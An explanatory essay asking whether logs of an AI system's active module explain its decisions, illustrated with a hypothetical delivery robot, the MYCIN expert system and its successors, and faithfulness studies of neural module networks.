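# Does recording which internal module acted explain an AI agent's decision?

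## What a module log records, and what an explanation must add

A module log records which part of an AI system was active at each step. Many AI systems consist of separable parts, or modules, that take turns. A rule-based program applies one rule after another, a walking robot switches between a sub-policy for level ground and one for stairs, and a language model that works as an agent calls a search tool and then a calculator. The selector that picks the module for each step may be a fixed list of priorities, a trained network or the language model itself. Its choices are easy to record, usually with a human-readable label such as "search" or "stairs", and some developers offer the resulting logs as explanations of what their agents did.

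A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements. Its four modules handle route following, obstacle avoidance, kerb crossing and docking. Ten times a second, a selector gives one of them control of the steering. One afternoon the robot swerves left, and the log for that moment reads "obstacle avoidance active". A pedestrian who had to jump aside complains, and the company sends her the log line.

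If a bin stood in the robot's path, the log line fits what most people would take from it, that the robot went round an obstacle. The same line would appear if the pavement had been empty and the camera software had classified a lamp post's shadow as a solid object. It would also appear if the bin was there but the pavement bent sharply left at that spot, around a planter. In that case, any of the four modules would have swerved, because they all keep to the pavement, so the choice of module made no difference to the pedestrian.

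The differences between these situations matter for a complaint or a repair. To tell them apart, we need to know why the selector chose this module, what the module does, and whether another choice would have changed the outcome. The bin and shadow cases differ on the first question, and the planter case changes the answer to the third. The second is easy to overlook because the module has a label, but an engineer wrote that label, perhaps before training began, and it may not describe what the module does. If the module is a trained network, it may have learned to steer towards brighter ground, which on most days is also the open ground. It would then pass its tests but steer towards a puddle that reflected the sky.

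### How much a log can carry

There is a hard limit on how much the bare log can reveal about the robot's actions, and it follows from the definitions of information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A quantity with n equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ n, and any less even spread over the same n values has a lower one. Let A be the action and L the log entry. The information that L gives about A is the drop in uncertainty about A once one has read L:

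I(A;L) = H(A) − H(A|L)

The quantity is symmetric, so it also equals the drop in uncertainty about the log entry once one has seen the action:

I(A;L) = H(L) − H(L|A)

The last term cannot be negative. The information therefore cannot exceed H(L), the entropy of the log.

Say the robot has sixteen possible actions, each a combination of speed and steering angle, and all equally likely. The uncertainty about the action is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. With four modules, the entropy of the log is at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. So the log removes at most 2 of the 4 bits, which leaves, on average, at least as much uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely actions.

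The log provides 2 bits of information about the action only if the four modules are active equally often and each has four actions that no other module uses. A real delivery robot would spend most of its day following the route. If route following is active 90% of the time and the other modules share the rest equally, the entropy of the log falls to about 0.63 bits. The log provides even less information about the action when modules share actions, and none when all four use the sixteen actions with the same frequencies.

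The limit applies to the average entry, and single entries can exceed it. If docking is active one-sixteenth of the time and always halts the robot, which no other module does, then the entry "docking active" is enough to identify the robot's action. The limit also applies only to a log that records nothing but modules. A log that includes sensor readings has higher entropy and can carry more information. But if the selector's rule is deterministic, someone who knows the rule and already has the sensor readings can work out which module ran, so the module entry adds nothing for them.

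### Why information is not yet explanation

With more modules, the log can hold more information about the robot's action. If the robot has sixteen modules, each labeled with the one action it controls, the log carries all 4 bits needed to identify the action. Anyone who reads "swerve left active" then knows exactly what the robot did, but still doesn't know why.

Philosophers of science have standard examples of facts that help predict something without explaining it. A falling barometer allows one to predict a storm but, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is not part of the storm's explanation. Similarly, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but neither explains why the pole is that tall.

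The standard example of a further defect in "Swerve left active" comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Asked why opium puts people to sleep, a medical candidate answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make the senses drowsy. Elanor Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* distinguishes the objections to this answer. One is that it is circular, because having a dormitive virtue seems to be the same thing as reliably causing sleep. Joseph Glanvill made a similar complaint in 1665 about the claim that fire burns because of its heat, calling it "an empty dry return to the Question". A defender can reply that the virtue is something separate that underlies the pattern, but then it is mysterious, since the only evidence for it is the sleep. Others object that the answer leaves out the causes. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine that bind to receptors in the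 brain, and "dormitive virtue" is only a placeholder for that account.

Taylor still gives the candidate some credit, because his answer points to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. Comparisons, such as "Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah because only Laura had taken opium," are also more acceptable than general statements. Much the same is true of module labels. "The robot avoided an obstacle because obstacle avoidance was active" is close to the candidate's reply. "This robot swerved and the one behind it did not, because only this one had switched to obstacle avoidance" is more useful, because a technician would know from it which code to open first.

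We can describe what is still missing using James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which requires an explanation to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E on this account if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An explanation combines a general relationship of this kind with the actual conditions, so that we can work out how E would have changed under other conditions. Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a long charged wire partly because it also gives the field for a wire shaped like a loop. A man's birth-control pills do not explain why he fails to get pregnant, because he would not get pregnant without them either.

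At the planter, the active module explains no more than the man's pills do. At the bin, the log line can become part of an explanation, but only when combined with a generalisation such as "this module steers away from anything that the range sensor detects within a metre and a half". We can then work out what the robot would have done if the bin had been two metres away, or if mud had covered the sensor. Such generalisations hold only within a limited range. Hooke's law fails when someone stretches a spring too far, and a description of a module that engineers checked only in daylight may fail at night.

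### Three levels of evidence

The log alone cannot supply those answers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on three levels. The first level is association, or whether A goes together with B. The second is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The third is counterfactual, or whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this ranking to research on the insides of language models, along with Pearl's rule that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next level up.

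Their worked example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a pattern of activity in one layer predicts refusal, researchers may say that they can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting that activity changes the refusal rate, they have shown that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that this is the only mechanism or that it will hold up against new kinds of attack. To claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt it complied with, they need evidence about that run.

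A month of the delivery robot's logs provides evidence of association. The logs may show that obstacle avoidance was active in nine of every ten swerves. This doesn't establish that the module caused them, because an object in the path leads to both the log entry and the need to turn, and another module might have turned just as well. To get evidence from intervention, the engineers would have to override the selector on a sample of runs, force route following in place of obstacle avoidance, and compare how often the robot swerves. That comparison would give an average over runs, but the pedestrian is complaining about one swerve, and whether another module would have spared her is a counterfactual question.

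Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, in part because one has to specify what stays fixed while one thing changes. Engineers who have saved the robot's complete state have an advantage because they can replay the moment in a simulator with a different module in control, but they still have to decide what to hold fixed. If the selector runs as usual, it may return control to obstacle avoidance a tenth of a second later, and the robot swerves anyway. If they lock out obstacle avoidance for ten seconds, the robot they are studying differs from the one the company deployed.

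Interventions can also lead people to mistake a sufficient cause for a necessary one. Suppose switching on obstacle avoidance makes the robot swerve. If other modules can also make it swerve, ablating obstacle avoidance (removing it to see what changes) may have no effect.

Overstatement of this kind looks common. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as saying more than their methods could support. The annotators judged the strength of a claim by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so some of the gap may be due to loose wording. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings. A label like "obstacle avoidance" can overstate in the same way, because it describes a purpose while the log records which code ran.

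### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can satisfy the person who receives it and still be wrong about the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that other researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Developers can train a separate text generator on human-written explanations, and it will produce plausible reasons that may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not match the model's reasoning. The judge may well be worse off than with no explanation.

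Barring a bug, a module log correctly records that obstacle avoidance was active, so it seems safer than a text generator. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim researchers should test by the same methods they apply to explanations produced after the fact. In the case of the shadow, the log entry is true, but the pedestrian draws an unfaithful explanation from the entry and its label, namely that something stood in the way.

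Asking people whether an explanation seems right will not show whether it reflects the system's reasoning, since anyone who knew how the system worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help because the explanations would look more sensible when the model was right, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

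Jacovi and Goldberg would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or ranges of input, and ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. They do not require perfect faithfulness, because any interpretation is an approximation and by definition loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it is wrong. For a bare module log, the entropy limit quantifies part of that loss. "Obstacle avoidance active" may be good enough for a technician working out which module drains the battery, but it is a poor answer to the pedestrian.

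### Locating a function as a first step

A respectable case for the log comes from the philosophy of biology. In the life sciences, explaining something often means finding its mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. Researchers look for mechanisms by dividing the system into parts and its task into operations (decomposition), and by assigning the operations to the parts (localization). A labelled module log is a set of localization claims, each stating that a particular part was doing a particular job at a particular moment.

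In *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, Bechtel describes claims that locate mental operations in parts of the brain as a core element of mechanistic explanations of mental abilities. In 1881 Munk located basic visual processing in the occipital lobe, based on studies of animals with damage there. When Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in that region in the 1960s, the cells seemed only to detect edges. Researchers then looked further forward in the brain and found areas that respond to motion, colour and shape. Munk's claim was far too coarse, but it gave later researchers a place to start.

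Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, follows Bechtel and Robert Richardson in observing that a successful localization identifies which part produces an effect but not how. The researcher must then explain how that part works. Ylikoski thinks failures can be more instructive, because they show that the researcher has divided the task wrongly or not finely enough. The shadow on the pavement is an example of such a failure. The engineers learn from it that detecting an object and steering round it are separate operations, which they had grouped under one label.

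In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver places accounts of mechanisms on a scale from sketches, which have gaps, to ideally complete descriptions. Sketches often hide their gaps behind what he calls filler terms, such as "process", "encode" and "activate". These terms are harmless while people remember that they stand for work still to be done, but people who forget this have only an illusion of understanding. Craver commends Hodgkin and Huxley for avoiding this mistake. Their 1952 equations reproduced many electrical features of nerve cells, but they insisted that they had not explained the nerve impulse. "Obstacle avoidance" is also a filler term. An engineer can open the module and replace the term with thresholds and steering angles, but the pedestrian has only the term itself.

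Builders of modular AI know where one module's code ends and the next begins, whereas biologists spent decades mapping the brain's regions. But the system's work may not divide along the same lines as its code. Localization presupposes that a system is nearly decomposable, meaning that what happens inside a part depends mostly on that part and only weakly on the others. Bechtel, who defends localization, accepts that what a brain region does varies substantially with its interactions with other regions. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, go further and argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience involve neither localization nor decomposition. The same could be true of the robot. If the engineers train its four modules together, route following may come to depend on obstacle avoidance to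 correct its drift, and then neither label describes a job that one module does alone.

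## MYCIN: a medical program that reported which rule it used

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Its modules were several hundred if-then rules, which the researchers wrote by hand with help from medical experts. The modules' labels were much less likely than the delivery robot's to differ from what the modules did. During a consultation, MYCIN could print, in English, the rule it was using, so it is a favourable case for explaining a decision by naming the active module.

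The developers planned for explanations from the start because they expected doctors to reject advice that came without reasons. According to *Explanation as a Topic*, respondents in a later survey of 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

### How WHY and HOW worked

Rule 9 is typical. If an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, where 1 means certain.

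MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it started from a goal and worked back to the facts needed to reach it. To identify an organism, it gathered every rule that drew a conclusion about identity and tried them one by one. If a rule depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal with its own rules. If a fact had no rules, the program prompted the doctor for it. The part of MYCIN that carried out this process, the rule interpreter, was its selector.

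As MYCIN ran, it built a record, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues call the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal and the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried. If a rule failed, the node also held the reason. When a rule set up a new goal, that goal became a branch below it.

The two main commands were WHY, which moved up this tree, and HOW, which moved down it. A doctor who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the rule that needed the answer and the goal it served, with the conditions already established listed separately from those still open. Typing WHY again moved up another level. In one example, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The first WHY brings up Rule 37, which would help to determine the organism's category, and the second brings up Rule 3, which uses the category to identify the organism. The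 doctor then asks how MYCIN established the gram stain. MYCIN answers that the doctor supplied it, and gives the number of the question.

The tree could also show why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN cited Rule 33, the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. The rule required a round organism, and this one was a rod.

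Sometimes the record was detailed enough to estimate whether a particular rule had mattered. For one organism, MYCIN listed its certainty that the identity was *E. coli* as 0.47 after Rule 21, 0.55 after Rule 84 and 0.74 after Rule 3. The program combined two supporting certainties, x and y, into x + y(1 − x). Rule 3 must therefore have contributed about 0.42, since 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 is about 0.74. Without Rule 84, the total would have been 0.47 + 0.42 × 0.53, or about 0.69. *E. coli* would then have fallen behind the next candidate, *Bacteroides*, at 0.70. This assumes that Rule 84 affected nothing else, which the developers could have checked by removing the rule and running the case again.

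### Three rules and a question about steroids

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and later became a thorough critic of it. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces part of a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. Question 23 is whether Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY three times.

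The first answer is Rule 343, by which Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed if he is not a compromised host. The second is Rule 395, by which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. The third is Rule 543, which concerns the cause of the infection. MYCIN has already established that Smith has bacterial meningitis and that there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism. If he is receiving corticosteroids, the rule provides evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and, more weakly, for two other bacteria. MYCIN therefore asked about Smith's general condition to help identify the organism causing his meningitis.

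The doctor answers no, and MYCIN concludes, without asking about steroids, that Smith has not had them. When the user later asks whether it considered steroids, MYCIN replies that Rule 543 could have used that fact but that the condition was already known to be false. When the user asks how that was established, it cites Rule 395 and question 23. A doctor who had seen steroids on Smith's chart could use these replies to trace the mistake to a single answer.

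These explanations were faithful. The rules produced the advice, and the rule on the screen was the one the interpreter had applied, translated from program code by filling in templates. Scott and colleagues had the explanation routines read the rules directly, but they wrote what the routines needed to know about the interpreter into them by hand. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the explanations could have become wrong.

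MYCIN's responses were also partial. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes them as accurate for a portion of the program's reasoning, and says that a user who wanted the overall scheme had to display all the rules involved. Even someone who did so for Smith would not learn why steroids point to *E. coli*. Rules 343 and 395 are even more puzzling because they go from effect to cause. Steroids suppress the immune system, and the rules infer that a patient whose immune system is not suppressed is not taking steroids. MYCIN printed them in the same form as a rule that goes from cause to effect.

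MYCIN could interpret WHY only as a request for the rule that needed the current fact and the goal that rule served. Randall Davis, who developed the facility, pointed out in 1976 that the program lacked the knowledge to answer the question in any other sense.

### What the rules left out

One of MYCIN's rules, which bothered Clancey from his first months on the project, was not to prescribe tetracycline to patients under eight years old. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. It is correct because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Nothing in MYCIN mentioned bones or teeth, and the program could apply the rule without that information because those steps are the same for every child.

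The omission matters when a case is unusual. If an infection may kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, the cure matters more than discoloured teeth, and Clancey observes that someone who knows the reason for the rule can deliberately break it. A reader can use the printed rule to answer one what-if question, whether a nine-year-old could have the drug, but not to decide what to do if the alternatives have failed.

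Adding the reason is harder than it sounds because the account of tetracycline can always go a step deeper, and soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation connects to something they already accept, as most do with discoloured teeth. But a satisfying explanation need not be true. For years, medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited that account, though it still works as a memory aid.

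The order of MYCIN's questions also had no diagnostic reasoning behind it, though a student might look for some. In one consultation, the program asked in quick succession about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection caught in hospital, inflammation of the throat, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when someone had entered them. It considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) for that reason alone. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) calls the order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". Because MYCIN tried all the rules for a goal, a different order would mostly have changed the sequence of questions rather than the diagnosis.

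The rule authors did choose the order of conditions within each rule. The order made no logical difference, but MYCIN checked conditions from first to last, so it determined what the program investigated first. The alcoholism rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. With the age condition first, MYCIN never asked whether a six-year-old drank. Rule 543 listed meningitis before bacterial infection, which made the program settle the general diagnosis before the specific one. Clancey worked out which goals the interpreter would complete first and recovered a nine-step plan, from whether there was an infection to which bacteria to treat. The rule authors had built a sensible strategy into MYCIN, but neither the rules nor the history tree identified it as one.

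Even the words and numbers in the printed rules could mislead. In many rules, the certainty factor combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement of how important it was to consider a disease when choosing treatment, so the 0.4 beside *E. coli* is not simply a probability. As people added rules, the term "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, so the label became vague even though MYCIN still performed correctly.

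### A teaching program exposes the gaps

Clancey discovered these problems when he tried to teach with MYCIN's rules. For his dissertation, Clancey (1979) built GUIDON, a program that took medical students through cases and tracked what they knew. It kept its teaching knowledge separate from its medical knowledge, which came from MYCIN. He had thought of the project as applied engineering, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanation facility could help a student.

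A doctor consulting the program may only want to check one piece of advice, but a student has to handle the next patient without it. GUIDON could show students every rule that MYCIN had used, but not why a rule was correct or how to decide what to investigate next.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support. Strategy is the plan that puts goals in order. For the steroids rule, the plan is to look early for anything that widens the range of possible diagnoses. Structure is the classification that lets someone apply the plan to medicine. Steroids belong among the things that compromise a patient's defences, and compromised patients with bacterial meningitis may be infected by unusual organisms. Support is the reason the rule holds. This rule holds because steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause disease.

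The review *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) draws a related distinction between three kinds of explanation, using the example of a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. A trace explanation cites the rule that connects a spluttering engine with the filter. A strategic explanation gives the reason for checking the fuel system first, which is that the symptoms pointed to it. A deep explanation describes how the clogged filter stops the engine, by keeping petrol from reaching the carburettor. A program can produce a trace explanation from the rules it already has, but someone must give it extra knowledge to produce the other two.

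### NEOMYCIN: writing down the strategy

Clancey and his colleagues then rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN. As Clancey and Letsinger describe in *NEOMYCIN*, the new program stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. They spent many hours consulting the people who wrote the original rules, because nobody had recorded the purpose of many of the rules' conditions.

Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, report that the strategy consisted of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules" for carrying them out, none of which mentioned medicine. The WHY command now moved up through the tasks. When the program asked how severe a patient's headache was, it explained that it was trying to characterise the information it had just received. When it asked whether she had been in hospital recently, it explained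 that it was filling out its information with general questions about her medical history. MYCIN would have answered with a rule about a disease.

Hasling and colleagues left it to future work to explain why the metarules came in a particular order and what justified them. Clancey concedes that the order of some was arbitrary. NEOMYCIN also did not store the medical reasons behind its rules, so its explanations of strategy did not solve the tetracycline problem. In trials, people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy.

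A module log covers only what its designers have made into a module. NEOMYCIN could not adequately explain some of its actions because they took place inside ordinary program functions, outside its system of tasks. After the researchers rewrote two of these functions as tasks and metarules, the explanations matched the program's activity more closely.

### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons for the code

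William Swartout addressed the missing support using a program from MIT that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In *XPLAIN* (1983), he compares such programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The digitalis program's developers had medical reasons for each step, but the code worked without including those reasons.

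When a doctor asked the old program why it requested the blood calcium level, it answered that it was beginning therapy, which involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This answer was true but nearly useless, and other explanations included bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to the list of "reasons of reduction", that was more likely to confuse a doctor than to help.

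To solve this, Swartout had another program, XPLAIN, write the adviser and record how it did so. XPLAIN started with the goal of administering digitalis and with two bodies of knowledge, the domain model and the domain principles. The domain model contained facts, for instance that high calcium, low potassium and excess digitalis all make parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to a fatal disturbance. The domain principles contained methods, such as checking for a finding that adds to a danger the drug also causes, and reducing the dose if it is present. XPLAIN searched the domain model for findings that fitted this method, wrote a step for each, and stored the match.

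The new adviser could therefore answer WHY with a medical reason. When it asked about potassium, it explained that low potassium and digitalis have the same effect on the heart, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. This explanation came from the same record that had produced the code, whereas a programmer can forget to update prewritten text when the code changes. XPLAIN also left bookkeeping steps out of its explanations to doctors. But the developer had to supply any numerical constants the adviser needed, so XPLAIN could explain why the dose should be reduced but not why it should be reduced by a particular fraction.

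Trying to supply reasons also exposed a mistake. The old adviser had treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as making the heart more sensitive to digitalis. It therefore multiplied the dose by 0.67, and accurately recorded this in its log each time. Myxedema did not fit the new principle, because its effect did not add to those of the other factors. Swartout's team returned to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation.

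### Clancey's second thoughts

By 1993, Clancey still thought his division into strategy, structure and support held up, but he had changed his mind about support. He had originally regarded it as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. In his *Notes*, he calls it a design rationale, a record of what was wrong with an earlier version of the model, judged by how people had used it, and why the developers changed it. People can give any number of rationales for or against a rule, and these change with circumstances. For the myxedema correction, a design rationale would record that the old adviser had put the disease among the sensitivities, and that this was a mistake because the disease acts through the kidneys. The next developer could use it to see what to reconsider if the doses turned out wrong, but it would not prove that the correction was right.

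Clancey also regretted writing "What Mycin Knows" on his printout of the rules in the 1970s. He now thought a more accurate title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". He no longer thought that better design could stop terms like "significance" from drifting in meaning as people added rules.

He writes that if he had seen things this way in 1975, he would have started by giving the medical students MYCIN itself, along with cases that showed what it could do. He would then have challenged them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed and to explain why.

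## Neural module networks: modules that did not do what their names said

MYCIN's developers wrote its rules by hand, so a rule's printed text described what it did. In a neural module network, people name the modules, but training determines what they do. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues proposed these networks for answering questions about pictures in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015). They started from the observation that "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?". A network could therefore have one reusable module for recognising dogs and another for classifying colours, and assemble the modules it needs for each question.

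### From a sentence to a program

Suppose a network has to judge whether "All the dogs are black" is true of a picture. A parser, which acts as the selector, turns the sentence into a program:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The program runs from the inside out. An object detector has already proposed boxes around the things in the picture, and `find[dogs]` gives each box a probability of containing a dog. `filter[black]` lowers those probabilities for boxes whose contents are not black. `count` turns a set of probabilities into a number, and `equal` compares the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. If the picture has one black dog and one white one, the counts should be 2 and 1, and the answer is "false".

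This program is a module log written in advance, and it looks like an explanation because every step has a name. It also records more than the delivery robot's log, since each module leaves an output that people can inspect. Developers presented these named, inspectable steps as a strength. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) trained a network to lay out its own programs. The network made nearly 50% fewer errors than the best attention-based methods on a test with synthetic images, and the researchers described the layouts it discovered as interpretable.

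The program explains the answer only if the modules do their jobs, and training usually checks only the answer. To count black dogs, a network would run `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. If `find` returns only the black dogs and `filter` passes on whatever it receives, the count is always right, so training on answers alone would not correct either module. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for accurate answers that obey the rules of the task but rest on the wrong concepts.

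### Marking the modules' work

Researchers had mostly judged module outputs by looking at a few examples, although Ronghang Hu and others tested in 2018 whether people could use the outputs to detect a network's failures. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues compared the outputs with answers people had marked by hand. They used 536 examples from NLVR2, a set of sentences about pairs of photographs, and 215 from DROP, a set of questions about passages on football games and history. They supplied the correct program for each example so that the parser's mistakes would not count against the modules.

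They called the measure module-wise faithfulness. For the photographs, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should return. A box from the network matched if the module gave it a probability above 0.5 and the area it shared with an expert's box was more than half of the area the two covered together. Precision (P) is the share of the module's chosen boxes that matched, and recall (R) is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. The highest attainable average was 0.89 rather than 1, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

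The network with the most flexible `count` module judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly but had a faithfulness F1 of 0.11. LXMERT, the model underneath it, has no modules and judged 71.7% correctly. In one case, `count` returned the right number, three, although `find` had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. For the sentence about black dogs, a basic network correctly answered "false" although `find` had missed one of the dogs. Someone who read these programs as explanations would have had a clear but wrong account of how the network reached a correct answer.

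The F1 score of 0.11 is low partly because of the scoring method. Average precision and recall were both 0.39, but F1 was much lower because the network tended to do well on one and badly on the other in the same example. When Subramanian and colleagues averaged over individual module uses instead of examples, the same network scored 0.39 out of an attainable 0.92. Their best repaired network scored higher under every method they tried, but averaging over module uses reduced its lead from 0.36 to 0.16.

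### Where the work went

The `count` module was part of the problem because it was too powerful. The flexible version received visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities from `find` and `filter`, so it could learn to pick out the black dogs itself, and the modules below it got little useful feedback. Subramanian and colleagues tried replacing it with a module that only adds up the probabilities and has nothing to learn, so the count can improve only if `find` and `filter` improve. But this method is crude, because twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one dog, and two overlapping boxes can count the same dog twice. A compromise they called Graph-count also doesn't receive the visual features, but it has fewer than 300 adjustable parameters, which it uses to discount overlapping and improbable boxes.

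Modules also received context through the word representations. LXMERT's representation of each word depends on the whole sentence, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may already include redness. `find[car]` can then return only the red cars, leaving nothing for `filter[red]` to remove. For one sentence containing "eating", `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was in effect searching for eating llamas. The fix was to blank out every word except those the module was supposed to use.

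The researchers also trained `find` and `filter` to produce correct intermediate outputs. Before the main training, they gave the network questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from another dataset, which included labelled boxes showing where the cars were.

| Image network | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` that only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 |
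| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, other words blanked | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, trained on outputs first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count with both repairs | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best network lost 2.5 points of accuracy and on average reached a little over half of the attainable faithfulness, but scores varied widely between objects. `find` scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. The label "find" therefore describes the module fairly well when the target is a dog, but is close to useless when it is a safety pin. The score for `relocate`, which moves from an object to a part of it, such as a tongue, even fell from 0.27 to 0.21, though such small targets are also hard for people to mark.

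Some module networks have done better. The review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) describes one that marks regions of an image. All its modules produced outputs of the same shape, so its developers could attach the final module to any earlier one and see an intermediate result as a picture. Most modules did their intended jobs, but one had become a preprocessing step. The review also notes that the remedies have drawbacks, because simpler modules can learn less and marked outputs take extra work.

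### Missing modules, and one that did everything

The text network used modules from *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019). For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", `find` should locate every field goal in the passage, `filter` should keep those in the second quarter, `find-max-num` should pick the longest, and `relocate` should move from that field goal to its kicker.

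If the designers leave out `find-max-num`, the program for finding the longest touchdown is just `find[touchdown]`. `find` then has to return only the longest touchdown, although its name suggests it returns every touchdown. In one example from a network without sorting modules, Subramanian and colleagues saw `find[touchdown run]` miss a two-yard touchdown.

Text modules spread a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. To score one, the researchers took the probability p that it gave to each phrase it should have selected, and added up the negative logarithms:

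I = −Σ log p

Lower scores are better. A phrase that receives half the probability adds 0.69 to the score, and one that receives 1% adds 4.6. Because the phrases share the total probability, the best possible score for a module that should select three of them is 3 log 3, or about 3.3. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for judging one alone.

A network given correct programs for 4,000 training questions scored 11.2 on faithfulness (lower is better) and 65.3 on answers (F1, out of 100). The researchers then added training on the outputs of the modules that find numbers and dates, using targets they had extracted automatically. Faithfulness improved to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly to 65.7. Modules without targets of their own also improved, with `find` going from 13.7 to 7.6.

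The evidence that missing modules do harm is weaker than the paper suggests. Without the sorting and comparison modules, faithfulness was 8.4, which the paper calls a significant deterioration. That is worse than 6.5, but better than the 11.2 of the network that had those modules but no training on outputs. Having the right module does not ensure faithfulness either. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, found that when a question asked for the longest field goal, `find[field goal]` tended to return only that one, leaving the next module, `find-max-num`, nothing to sort.

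Designers can also add a module that does too much. `extract-answer` reads an answer straight from the passage, for questions that the other modules cannot handle. In networks that had seen no correct programs, including it raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the faithfulness score from 6.9 to 9.5 (lower is better). Whenever the parser chose it, the other modules missed a chance to learn, and the shared text encoder learned to do the reasoning internally. A log entry reading "`extract-answer` active" would be true but would explain almost nothing about how the network reached its answer.

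### Whether faithful modules generalise better

If `find` really finds things, it should also work in programs that were not in the training data. In tests with images, Subramanian and colleagues did not find that faithfulness helped in this way. The least faithful network tended to do best on programs longer than any in training, programs with more filters, and a new combination of modules.

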